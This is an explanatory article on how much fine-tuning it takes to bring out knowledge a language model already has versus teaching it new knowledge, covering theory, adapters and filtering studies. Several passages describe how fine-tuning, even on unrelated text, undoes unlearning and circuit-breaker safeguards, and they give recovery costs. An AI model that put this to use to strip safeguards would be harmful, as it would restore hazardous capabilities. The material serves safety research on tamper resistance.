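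Growth in total EDL speeds up only until n = K, when the examples have covered 63 per cent of the concepts, and then slows down. This is because the formula implies that each further example adds about Δue^(−u) bits, which is largest at u = 1. The paper's proposition is therefore wrong to say that EDL accelerates as the number of examples approaches K ln K, when nearly all the concepts have been covered. With the numbers in the table, an extra example adds 1.84 bits at n = 100 but only 0.23 bits at n = 461, which is K ln K.

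### Does the model need every concept?

The model needs about K ln K examples to meet all K concepts, but many tasks don't require all of them. To meet a share c of the concepts, it needs about K ln(1/(1 − c)) examples. For a fixed share, this is a constant multiple of K: 0.7K for half of the concepts, 1.6K for 80 per cent, and 2.3K for 90 per cent. If a task has ten times as many concepts, 80 per cent coverage takes ten times as many examples, while full coverage takes more than ten times as many.

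Which case applies depends on how a task combines its concepts. If each question tests a single concept, a model with 80 per cent coverage answers 80 per cent of them correctly. A procedure with many steps requires higher coverage. Suppose that each question draws on ten of the 100 concepts, chosen at random, and that missing any one of them makes the answer wrong. After 161 examples the model has met 80 per cent of the concepts, but it answers only about 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent, of the questions correctly. It needs about 381 examples to reach 80 per cent. Near the end of training, a small gain in coverage produces a large gain in performance, so a test that scores only complete answers could show a sudden jump even though the model had been learning concepts all along.

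Examples may also combine concepts. If every demonstration uses five concepts, covering all 100 takes a little over 100 demonstrations, instead of the 519 needed when each uses only one. A long worked solution can therefore save data by covering several concepts at once, as well as by having room for more bits.

Instead of collecting examples at random, a trainer who knows what the 100 concepts are can write one example for each and cover them all with exactly 100. The model still absorbs KΔ = 500 bits, now at 5 bits per example. The number of bits is therefore a steadier measure of what the model lacked than the number of examples, which depends on how well the trainer chose them. However, a trainer who can list and illustrate all the concepts already has most of the knowledge.

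### One switch or many?

The claim that elicitation needs the same amount of data whatever K is depends on the assumption that a single choice governs every concept. Suppose a model knows 100 capital cities, and a developer has trained it to hide them. If this training produced one general habit, such as answering every geography question with "I don't know", a single example with a real answer may be enough to undo it. But the training might have produced 100 separate habits, one for each country, in which case an example about Paris would not get the model to name Lima.

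Each separate switch with two equally likely settings takes 1 bit, so 100 of them take 100 bits. The formula log2 m still holds, but m is now the number of ways to set all the switches, which grows with the number of switches, K, and is 2¹⁰⁰ here. If each switch has eight equally likely settings, it takes 3 bits, and the total is 300 bits.

With separate switches, the coupon collector problem applies again, because the model can't set a switch correctly until it has seen an example that involves it. It needs 519 random examples on average to set all 100. EDL follows the same curve as in teaching, with Δ = 1 bit instead of 5, so it peaks at 0.30 bits per example at n = 179 and then falls. A trainer who looked only at the curve's shape would wrongly conclude that the model was learning the 100 capitals, when it already knew them.

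In an intermediate case, the developer's training might have created one habit for each of ten regions, and eliciting all the capitals would then take ten bits. Experiments are needed to find out whether unlocking one skill in a real model unlocks others, and the results will determine how far we can trust the elicitation formula.

Sharing between concepts can also reduce the data needed for teaching. The coupon model assumes that nothing learned about one concept helps with another, which is its biggest difference from a real network. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studied the same kind of learner, which stores every labelled item it has seen and fails on every new one. Novikov says that his version leaves out the transfer of skills, interference between them, and generalisation. Where a single rule covers many facts, as repeated addition does for the times table, the data needed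 for teaching may grow much more slowly than the number of facts.

The two formulas therefore differ both in whether the knowledge was there at the start and in how much is shared between concepts, with complete sharing in the elicitation model and none in the teaching model. A hundred latent skills that must be switched on separately can need more examples than a hundred absent skills that follow from a single rule. Having the knowledge in the parameters does guarantee, at least for an ideal learner, that each concept needs little information. Switching on a known capital takes about one bit, but a model that has never come across the country may have to pick from a thousand plausible names, which takes about 10 bits.

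### When some concepts are rare

So far every concept has been equally common, which is the case where collecting them all at random takes the fewest draws on average. Doumas proves a version of this in which half of the coupons have fixed frequencies relative to one another. The expected number of draws is then smallest when the coupons in the other half are all equally common.

Uneven concept frequencies can greatly increase the number of examples needed. Suppose that 50 of the 100 concepts share 99 per cent of the examples and the other 50 share the remaining 1 per cent. Doumas's method counts only the draws that bring a rare coupon, which here is an example of a rare concept. Collecting all 50 rare concepts takes about 225 of these draws if they are equally common. Since only one example in 100 covers a rare concept, the model needs about 22,500 examples to collect all 50, compared with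 519 to collect all 100 concepts when they are equally common.

An average score would hide most of this. The first 227 or so examples typically cover all 50 common concepts but only two of the rare ones. Yet with Δ at 5 bits, the test loss has already fallen from 5 bits above the floor to about 0.1 bits above it, and the loss curve appears to have levelled off.

Donoway and colleagues model the effect by treating the data as a mixture of K subdistributions, where subdistribution j supplies a share πⱼ of the examples. Learning a rule that saves Δ bits per example on that share lowers the average test loss by πⱼΔ bits. Each rare concept in the example has a share of 0.0002, so learning one lowers the average loss by 0.001 bits, and learning all 50 lowers it by 0.05 bits.

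Once each concept has appeared often enough, each has added the same Δ bits to total EDL, although the paper also says that a subdistribution's contribution is proportional to its share. Its formula multiplies that share, πⱼ, by a "learning gap", the average amount by which the loss on that subdistribution exceeded its final level during training. A common concept appears many times but is surprising only once, so its average gap is small. A rare concept appears only a few times, so the one surprise raises its average gap more, which offsets its smaller share. In the example, the 50 rare concepts supply 250 of the 500 bits, even though they account for only 1 per cent of the possible improvement in average loss. The benefit of learning a rare rule is therefore proportional to its share, but the total information the model eventually absorbs in learning it is not.

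A trainer can change the frequencies in a dataset. Someone who cares only about the rare half can leave out everything else and need 225 examples instead of 22,500, although those 225 are then hard to find.

### Real data have long tails

Two groups of concepts are a simplification. Frequencies in many real collections follow Zipf's law, under which they fall off as a power of rank. The most common words in a text appear constantly and a very long tail of others appears once or twice. Hutter worked out what this does to the toy learner. With K equally common items, the share of new questions it can't answer shrinks as e^(−n/K). For K = 100, every further 69 examples cut it in half. If the k-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+β), the share shrinks only as a power of n:

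unlearned share ∝ n^(−β/(1+β))

With β = 1, the exponent is −1/2, so halving the unlearned share takes four times as much data. With β = 0.5, it takes eight times as much. After n examples, the learner has probably met the items with frequencies well above 1/n but not those with frequencies well below it. Under Zipf's law, there are always more of these rarer items.

Novikov derives the same exponent and reports that it had appeared independently in studies of debugging, assembly and repair work. Neural networks don't simply memorise items, so the result may not hold for them. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) tested this on synthetic data built from layers of rules. For classification, Zipf frequencies turned an S-shaped learning curve into a power law with the predicted exponent, though only after a long initial phase.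 For predicting the next token, which is what language models do, the curve was a power law even with equal frequencies, and Zipf frequencies didn't change how fast it eventually fell. The toy model may therefore be a poor guide to exact rates in language models.

Long tails also make the proposed signature of teaching less reliable. For the one-example learner with Δ = 5 bits and β = 1, EDL per example is 2.0 bits after the first example, 1.9 after the second and 0.32 after the hundredth. It never rises, because the most common concept makes up 61 per cent of the data and repeats almost immediately. This learner learned everything it knows from the training set, yet its EDL per example declines steadily, as the theory predicts for elicitation.

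Total EDL grows from 2 bits to 32 over those hundred examples, and it keeps growing roughly as the square root of n. When a single switch governs the task, the total stops growing once the model has made its selection. A trainer should therefore check whether total EDL has levelled off, and not only whether EDL per example is falling. Levelling off doesn't prove that a single switch governs the task, though, because the total would also level off soon if the model were missing only a few concepts.

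The reverse mistake is also possible. Suppose a model needs only to select one of 32 ways of responding, but the training steps are so small that its loss falls evenly from 5 bits to zero over 50 examples. EDL per example rises to 2.55 bits at n = 50 and then declines, and the total is about 128 bits, whereas an ideal learner would have needed 5. The small steps caused the rise, and the model learned no new concept. Novikov makes a similar point about learning curves in general: several mechanisms produce the same shape, so the mechanism can't be inferred from the shape. EDL has the same weakness because it is calculated entirely from the loss curve. In this case, repeating the run with larger steps can help separate the two explanations. If small steps caused the rise, the peak should move towards the first few examples. If the model is collecting concepts, and already learns each one from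 a single example, the peak should stay near 1.79K, because the model still has to encounter examples of the concepts it hasn't learned.

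## What do experiments show when models learn what they know and what they lack?

Models generally need much less fine-tuning to use what they already know than to learn what they lack. The gap ranges from less than a factor of two to about a factor of a hundred, depending on how researchers established what a model lacked, how they hid what it already knew, and whether they measured fine-tuning in bits or in the amount of training text. A model can also learn slowly because of a poor training recipe or too few repetitions, and some experiments distinguish these causes from missing knowledge much better than others.

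### The two signatures in real models

*Bits That Count* tests the theory most broadly. Its experiments covered Meta's Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. TinyStories is a dataset of very simple children's stories. A model trained only on it presumably lacks most of what these tasks require, which makes it suitable for experiments on teaching new capabilities.

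As the training set grew, EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation but rose at first in teaching, according to the summary in Donoway and colleagues' theory paper. Both patterns held across the three model families, on both arithmetic and reasoning tasks.

The simple models of selection and collection predict these curve shapes. But small training steps or a long tail of rare concepts can reverse them, so the match supports the theory only if evidence other than the curve shows what the model knew beforehand.

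EDL dropped to nearly zero when the researchers shuffled the labels, as the theory predicts. But this control can't help distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge, because shuffled labels contain nothing to elicit or teach.

### Teaching a skill first

A stronger test changes what the model knows and keeps the target task the same. Donoway and colleagues did this with a target task that required multiplication. At first, the model showed the signature of teaching. They then taught it to multiply in operator notation, with problems such as 6 × 7 = 42, before training it on the target task. This time the model showed the signature of elicitation, and what they call "information thresholds" fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. With a reduction of that size, a task that had needed 500 bits would need between 5 and 50.

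The "information thresholds" that fell could be the bits needed to reach a given performance, or the bits per trainable parameter at which an adapter starts to do worse than full fine-tuning. The second reading is possible because the same paper says elsewhere that pre-teaching shifted these capacity thresholds by more than a factor of ten. The two quantities would fall by the same factor if the task needed an adapter of the same size before and after pre-teaching.

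The experiment is good evidence that prior knowledge causes the difference, because a training recipe that was just slow should have been slow both times. But a recipe may work badly for teaching and well for eliciting, which would exaggerate the gap. This could easily happen with multiplication, since Bai and colleagues found that standard fine-tuning failed to teach long multiplication until they added a second training target.

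Pre-teaching may also have helped in ways unrelated to multiplication, such as by making the model better at handling numbers in general or at giving short numerical answers. One could check this by teaching another copy of the model addition, with the same number of examples in the same notation. If that copy needed nearly as little information on the target task, the benefit would not be specific to multiplication.

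Teaching a model multiplication beforehand still takes information. If the model absorbs 500 bits while learning to multiply and 5 bits on the target task, the total is 505. But different people may supply the two parts. If a developer teaches a model to multiply and then publishes it, anyone who downloads it needs to supply only the 5 bits for the target task.

### What the adapter thresholds mean

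One way to compare an adapter with full fine-tuning is by the performance gap recovered, which is the share of full fine-tuning's improvement that the adapter achieves. If the untuned model scores 20%, the fully fine-tuned model 80% and the model with the adapter 65%, the adapter has recovered 45 of the 60 points, or 75%.

Donoway and colleagues report that adapters fell well behind full fine-tuning once EDL passed a threshold of about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter in elicitation and more than 1 bit per parameter in teaching. An adapter with a million parameters would therefore start to fall behind at 10,000 to 100,000 bits in elicitation, but only above a million bits in teaching.

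If an adapter can absorb more than 1 bit per parameter when it learns something new, then at least nine tenths of its capacity is still unused at 0.1 bits per parameter. So the threshold can't be the point where the adapter is full in elicitation, though it may be in teaching.

Donoway and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to the smaller amount of information that elicitation requires, and they leave the theoretical basis open. Simple arithmetic might explain much of the difference. Suppose a task needs an adapter with a million parameters, whether or not the model already has the skill. If teaching takes a million bits and elicitation takes 10,000, the thresholds are 1 and 0.01 bits per parameter. The thresholds would then differ a hundredfold only because the amounts of information do.

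The thresholds therefore don't show that elicitation works with smaller adapters. To test that, researchers have to vary the number of trained parameters directly, as in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*.

Suppose a trainer expects a task to require 50,000 bits. Dividing by the thresholds in *Bits That Count*'s predictions about LoRA gives an adapter of 500,000 to 5 million parameters if the task is elicitation, but no more than 50,000 if it is teaching. So the trainer has to know which kind of learning is involved before using the rule, and a wrong guess could make the adapter a hundred times too large or too small.

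### How much a parameter can hold

The threshold for teaching is close to an older estimate of how much knowledge a language model can store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They drew the facts at random, so a model could not infer one from another, and the number of bits needed to store them was known.

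Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. Storing each parameter in 8 bits left the capacity unchanged, while using 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter.

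After training on each fact only 100 times, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Models of the same design stored twice as much with more repetition, so the first models had not reached their capacity. This is some of the clearest evidence distinguishing a capacity limit from slow training. It also shows that real learning can take far more repetition than in the coupon-collector model, which treats a single example of a concept as enough.

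Irrelevant text made the problem worse. When it made up seven eighths of the training text, the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if each fact appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 if each appeared 1,000 times. Putting a special marker before the useful text reduced the twentyfold loss to about twofold. A fact can therefore appear in the training data a hundred times and still be missing from the model, even if the model has enough parameters to store it.

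The figures of 2 bits per parameter and a teaching threshold above 1 bit measure different things, though their resemblance is suggestive. Allen-Zhu and Li counted memorised facts in models trained from scratch. EDL counts only information that helps with new questions, and the adapters in the fine-tuning experiments were added to models that already contained a great deal of knowledge.

### Facts that a model half knows

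Most models have partial, uncertain knowledge of a given fact. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, studied such knowledge using terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard catalogue of the signs and symptoms of disease. Each term has a numerical identifier, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia.

They chose 800 terms and asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the identifiers. When the model always gave its most likely answer, it got 22 right. They then sampled 50 answers for each term, so that less likely answers could also appear, and counted a fact as latent knowledge if at least one answer was correct. A model guessing at random among the ontology's 18,961 identifiers would pass this test for fewer than three terms in a thousand.

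The researchers next trained a LoRA adapter on all 800 facts for up to 20 epochs, or passes through the data. Every fact appeared in five wordings in each epoch.

| | Latent facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a fact | 2.9 epochs | 11.4 epochs |
| Facts learned by epoch 20 | 98.4% | 69.7% |
| Fastest learning | 21.1% of facts per epoch, at epoch 2 | 9.7% of facts per epoch, at epoch 4 |

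The overall figure was 71.9%, which implies that only about 8% of the facts were latent. Of these, the facts that the model had got right in at least 10% of samples took an average of 1.0 epoch to learn, while the others took 3.4.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found that, at any given point in training, an unlearned latent fact was about 2.6 times as likely to be learned next as an unlearned fact with no sign of latent knowledge. Their statistical model adjusted for how often the terms and identifiers occurred in published articles and how many disease annotations each term had, in case latent facts were just the ones that appear most often in medical writing. The 2.6 figure is an average over the whole run, and the size of the advantage changed during training.

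A higher number of annotations also predicted faster learning. One possible reason is that 50 samples miss many facts the model knows only weakly. If the model gives the right identifier a probability of 1%, the identifier has about a 60% chance of never appearing in 50 samples, in which case the fact counts as absent.

The test therefore sets a cutoff on a continuous scale. A label with a probability of 1 in 50 carries 5.6 bits, while a model with no information about a seven-digit identifier would need about 23. The latent facts started out more probable, as the theory predicts, but the study doesn't show that the model learned them in a different way. In Li and Liu's terms, the latent facts were within the model's accessible support for a budget of 50 samples.

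The study also doesn't show that the method couldn't teach the unlearned facts. The model had stopped learning new latent facts by epoch 10, but it was still learning others at epoch 20, so more training would probably have raised the 69.7%. The model had seen every fact by the end of the first epoch, so lack of coverage can't explain the delay. At five wordings per epoch, the model needed an average of about 57 presentations to learn a fact it had no latent knowledge of.

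Limited adapter capacity is an equally poor explanation for the facts the model didn't learn. At about 23 bits each, 800 identifiers contain at most about 18,600 bits. An adapter of the size used here has about 168 million parameters, so storing all the identifiers would take roughly 0.0001 bits per parameter, far below even the threshold for elicitation. The model lacked the remaining facts at the start, and it still lacked them after training because training was slow.

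A second part of the study comes closer to isolating elicitation. The researchers trained the model on the identifiers of 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions, and tested it on 400 held-out terms. The identifiers are close to arbitrary, so learning one barely helps the model guess another. Of the 379 held-out terms that the model initially got wrong, it got 5.8%, or about 22, right at some point during training, and it did so more often for terms it had latent knowledge of. The training data didn't contain these answers, so fine-tuning probably brought out knowledge the model already had. The count is generous, though, because the model had 20 chances to get each term right and one success was enough.

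The choice of method can also make known material look unknown. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of fine-tuning, including one in which the model trains on its own attempts, guided by a copy of itself that can see the right answer. They conclude that this method works poorly in new subjects and suits those where the model already has some ability. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already answered 71% of multiple-choice biology questions correctly, and the method reduced its accuracy to 44%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 87%. Someone who had tried only the first method might have concluded that the model had little latent knowledge of biology.

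### Removing a subject before training

Researchers can remove a subject from a model's pretraining data instead of inferring from samples what the model lacks. They also train an otherwise identical model on the full data, then measure how much fine-tuning the filtered model needs to match it. To compare missing knowledge with hidden knowledge, they can apply unlearning to the full-data model, which is further training meant to make it forget the subject.

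In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compared unlearning biology with filtering biology articles out of the training data, using models of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They unlearned biology with RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representations of the unwanted subject. The unlearned model needed 13 million tokens of biology text to return to the normal loss on biology, while a model trained without biology articles needed 85 million. Removing articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well raised the figure only to 92 million.

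All these models had the same design and the same target, so the roughly sevenfold difference is good evidence that restoring hidden knowledge takes less training than teaching missing knowledge. In another version, the researchers confined what the model learned about biology to a small set of parameters, then removed that knowledge after training by setting those parameters to zero. That model needed 92 million tokens, the same number as one never trained on biology text.

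Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that the size of the gap depends heavily on the filter. They removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens to catch up as a model that had undergone RMU. When they instead removed individual medical words and phrases from every document, the ratio rose to 13.

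Stray sentences about the filtered topic probably account for much of this difference. A filter that classifies whole documents will often keep a farming article that mentions a disease. A model trained on many such articles knows more about the topic than the filter was meant to allow, so part of what looks like teaching may be eliciting what the model already knows.

The experiment also accounts for slow training better than most. For each model, Rathi and Radford chose the learning rate (which sets the size of training steps) that let it match its unfiltered counterpart in the fewest steps. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to training settings that happened to suit the unlearned model.

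The unlearned model caught up first during fine-tuning, although it started with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models. Judged by that loss alone, it would have seemed to have the least medical knowledge. The misreading and non-multiplying models had equal losses, but here the model with the hidden knowledge had the higher loss.

### Why the gap is smaller than in theory

Ratios of 1.5 to 13 are small compared with the "orders of magnitude" in *Bits That Count*, and 13 million tokens is far more than a single example. These differences must arise partly because the filtering experiments counted tokens rather than bits. A biology article is full of ordinary words that all these models can already predict, so its length is a poor measure of how much a model learns from it.

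RMU may also damage the connections that the model uses to recall biology, rather than only hiding the knowledge. Fine-tuning would then have to repair those connections as well as select the right way of responding. RMU may also have scrambled different topics separately, so that each needs its own examples, like the hundred capital cities hidden behind a hundred switches.

The ratio also depends on the target. To match the twin's loss on a whole subject, a model has to recover the subject's rare topics as well as its common ones. Rathi and Radford observed that the unlearned model's loss dropped steeply almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually, so the ratio might have been much larger if the target had been only the first half of the improvement.

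### Larger models and stronger tests

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers filtered out text on a sensitive area of biology, and the stricter filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times what models could withstand if they were trained on unfiltered data and given safeguards afterwards.

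Fine-tuning on unrelated text produced an even sharper contrast. All the safeguards the researchers added after pretraining relied on circuit breaking, which trains a model to divert its internal processing when an unwanted subject comes up. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid this protection but left the filtered models' scores on the sensitive subject unchanged. The articles didn't contain the missing facts, so training on them could only restore knowledge already in the parameters.

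The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. In terms of the concept model, the filter had removed many individual pieces of knowledge but left the ability to read and use them.

This study provides weaker evidence about training speed than Rathi and Radford's, because it used one learning rate for all the models, and a better recipe might have closed the gap sooner. Higher test scores also may not mean that a model knows more. Scores often rose when the researchers fine-tuned some filtered models on documents whose facts they had deliberately made wrong. They suspect that the documents made the models better at guessing from the style of the questions. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of their multiple-choice test. They therefore left out the questions that other models could answer from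 the options alone, and added a version that scores each answer separately.

In *LittleLearner*, Li (2026) trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 88 billion tokens of elementary school material, leaving out concepts, facts and vocabulary taught after fifth grade. The methods Li then tried helped the model make better use of what it knew but didn't raise its abilities beyond the curriculum. This result fits the distinction between elicitation and teaching, but it doesn't show how much suitable training the model would have needed to gain the missing abilities.

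It is still unclear how the amount of fine-tuning needed changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less computation for fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining computation, to catch up. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, report the opposite for models that predict protein sequences. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on the removed proteins. Recovery took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations) at 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million, and 14 to 24 at 3 billion.

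Much of that increase comes from model size, since each token takes more computation in a larger model. At the usual rate of about six operations per parameter per token, the 150-million-parameter model needed roughly 0.3 to 0.5 billion tokens and the 650-million-parameter model 1.1 to 1.2 billion. The largest model needed 0.8 to 1.3 billion, so the results don't show that it required more data than the 650-million-parameter model. Its range is wide because Maiwald and colleagues measured it at only four points during fine-tuning. They also had no unlearned model for comparison.

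The most expensive recovery cost only about 80 dollars in computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single fine-tuning run like those in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than 100 dollars if a suitable dataset is already available. Filtering may multiply the fine-tuning a model needs by ten, but the cost would still be small. Someone trying to restore missing knowledge may find it harder to get the examples than to pay for the training.

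## How small a change is enough to bring out a capability?

Training just 13 parameters (26 bytes) can raise the score of a language model with billions of parameters from 76% to 91% on a test of school mathematics. Besides measuring the information in the training labels, researchers can count the trained parameters or measure the length of a program that gets the model to do the task. Parameter count and program length can show that a change of a certain size is enough, but not that a smaller one would fail.

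### Training only a few parameters

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports experiments that trained only randomly chosen parameters, varied how many were trained, and compared the results with full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

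They found that a logistic curve fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. This S-shaped curve starts near zero, rises fastest at the halfway point and levels off towards 100%. Suppose such a curve, plotted against the logarithm of the parameter count, passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000. The ratio of recovered to unrecovered performance then rises from 1:1 to 19:1 over two tenfold increases in parameters. On a logistic curve, each tenfold increase multiplies this ratio by the same factor, so that factor is √19, or about 4.4. The model would recover 19% of the gap with 10 parameters, 81% with 1,000 and 99.7% with a million.

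The pattern held across task formats, subject areas, model sizes and model families. It also held for reasoning models and when models used more computation to answer.

"Up to 50%" of the gap describes the best cases, and it doesn't show how large the gap was. Half of the gap between 20% and 80% is 30 percentage points, but half of the gap between 70% and 74% is only 2. A pretrained model may also lose marks for answering in the wrong format, and changing a few parameters may be enough to fix that.

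### An adapter with 13 parameters

A neural network keeps most of its parameters in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + AB

The number of columns in A, called the rank, sets the size of the adapter. Even at rank 1, the smallest possible, an adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has about 3 million parameters.

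Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, designed a method called TinyLoRA to go much lower:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W and represent the few directions in which it acts most strongly. Each P is a small random matrix that never changes. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which set how much of each P to mix in. All the matrices in the network can share these numbers, so the whole adapter can shrink to a single trained number.

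Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a dataset with 7,500 training problems in school mathematics. In each of three passes through the dataset, the model attempted every problem four times and received a reward whenever its final answer was right. Its accuracy before training was 76%. Training one parameter raised this by about 4 percentage points, training 13 raised it to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%.

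Morris and colleagues also trained Qwen models on 8,523 harder problems and tested them on six sets of mathematics questions. Their average scores give these figures for the performance gap recovered:

| Model | 13–16 parameters | 196–252 | 392–504 | 100,352–129,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 29% | 80% | 88% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66% | 87% | 95% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | not tested | 29% | 70% | 80% |

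The mathematics model had the largest gap to close, about 22 points compared with 15 for the other two, and training 196 parameters closed much less of it.

These percentages are rough. The scores for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models come from an earlier study, so differences in testing may have shifted them. Nearly two thirds of the 7B-Instruct model's gain with 13 parameters came from two contest exams of only a few dozen problems each.

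The baseline for the headline result is also uncertain. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76% on GSM8K in the first experiment but 88.2% in the second. The model was the same, so the difference must come from how the researchers prompted it or marked its answers. Measured against the higher baseline, training 13 parameters added less than 4 points instead of 15. Part of the 15-point gain may therefore come from the model adapting to the first test's requirements rather than getting better at mathematics.

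Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Adapters with more parameters did tend to produce longer answers and earn higher rewards.

They also found that Llama 3 models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. One possible reason is that Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. If so, training the 13 parameters may partly bring out memorized solutions, which would still be elicitation but weaker evidence of reasoning.

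### Larger models need smaller changes

Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best performance, in absolute terms and not just relative to their size. Morris and colleagues suggest that training a handful of parameters may be enough to adapt a trillion-parameter model to many tasks.

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports a similar pattern for the amount of data. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, substantially improved its reasoning performance. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, even though their loss on held-out solutions fell. A rank-1 adapter with 0.03% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning also produced substantial gains in the 32-billion-parameter model. In work described by MATS,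 a training programme for AI safety researchers, a rank-1 adapter for the same model recovered 73 to 90% of full fine-tuning's performance on reasoning benchmarks.

The 7-billion-parameter model may have had more reasoning ability than the 29 solutions brought out. Morris and colleagues improved a model of the same family and size by training only 13 parameters, though they used a different training method and easier problems.

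### Why reinforcement learning needs less room

When Morris and colleagues trained the same adapters on worked solutions instead, the model reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. They estimate that supervised fine-tuning needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

Their explanation is that supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict every token of a solution, including its wording, without marking which tokens matter for getting the answer right. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the solution itself, and the trainer adds only whether the answer was right, which is at most 1 bit.

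*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, used the same argument to predict that small adapters would be enough for reinforcement learning. In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. They chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining had included data meant to improve its mathematics. The rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter, which has 3 million parameters, matched full fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, small adapters kept up at first but eventually learned more slowly, and this happened later for adapters of higher rank.

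Comparing rewards with parameters shows that an adapter has enough capacity, but not how much of it is needed. The 13-parameter experiment on GSM8K produced 7,500 × 4 × 3 = 90,000 rewards, which carry up to 90,000 bits. Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each can store only 208 bits. The model still improved, even though the adapter could store almost none of the information in the rewards.

Another explanation for the difference between the two methods is that the worked solutions weren't the model's own. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised fine-tuning might behave differently if the model trained on its own outputs. They compared how large an update each method needs, so their results don't settle whether reinforcement learning can also create capabilities.

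### How many bits are in 100 parameters?

An update to 100 parameters, at 16 bits each, can hold at most 1,600 bits of information, though Donoway and colleagues note that parameters rarely come close to this limit in practice. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for memorised facts, 100 parameters would hold 200 bits.

The real amount of information depends on how precisely someone has to set the parameters. Suppose one in every 1,000 possible settings of the adapter brings the model up to the target. If Alice and Bob agreed in advance on a long random list of settings, Alice would only have to tell Bob the position of the first one that works. That takes about 10 bits (log2 1,000), whether the adapter has 13 parameters or 13,000.

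The position and number format of the trained parameters also matter. Thinking Machines compared two adapters for Llama-3.1-8B with about 250 million parameters each. The one in the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, did clearly worse than the one in the layers that process each token separately. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, got 37.5% on GSM8K by adapting only the middle layers of a model, compared with 28% for a standard LoRA adapter with more parameters. Morris and colleagues got better results from 32-bit parameters than from twice as many 16-bit ones, which take up the same space.

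A low ceiling does rule out one explanation for the improvement. An adapter that stores at most 208 bits can't have memorised the answers to 7,500 problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to turn this idea into a guarantee about new problems. A simple version of such a guarantee says that, with 95% confidence, accuracy on new problems falls short of accuracy on the training problems by at most

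√((b ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

where b is the size of the adapter in bits and n is the number of training problems, drawn at random from the same source as the new ones. For b = 208 and n = 7,500, the shortfall is at most about 10 percentage points. For a rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters, the formula gives a limit far above 100 points, which guarantees nothing. The guarantee covers only what the adapter learned, so it can't exclude the possibility that the original model had already seen the test questions.

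### The superficial alignment hypothesis

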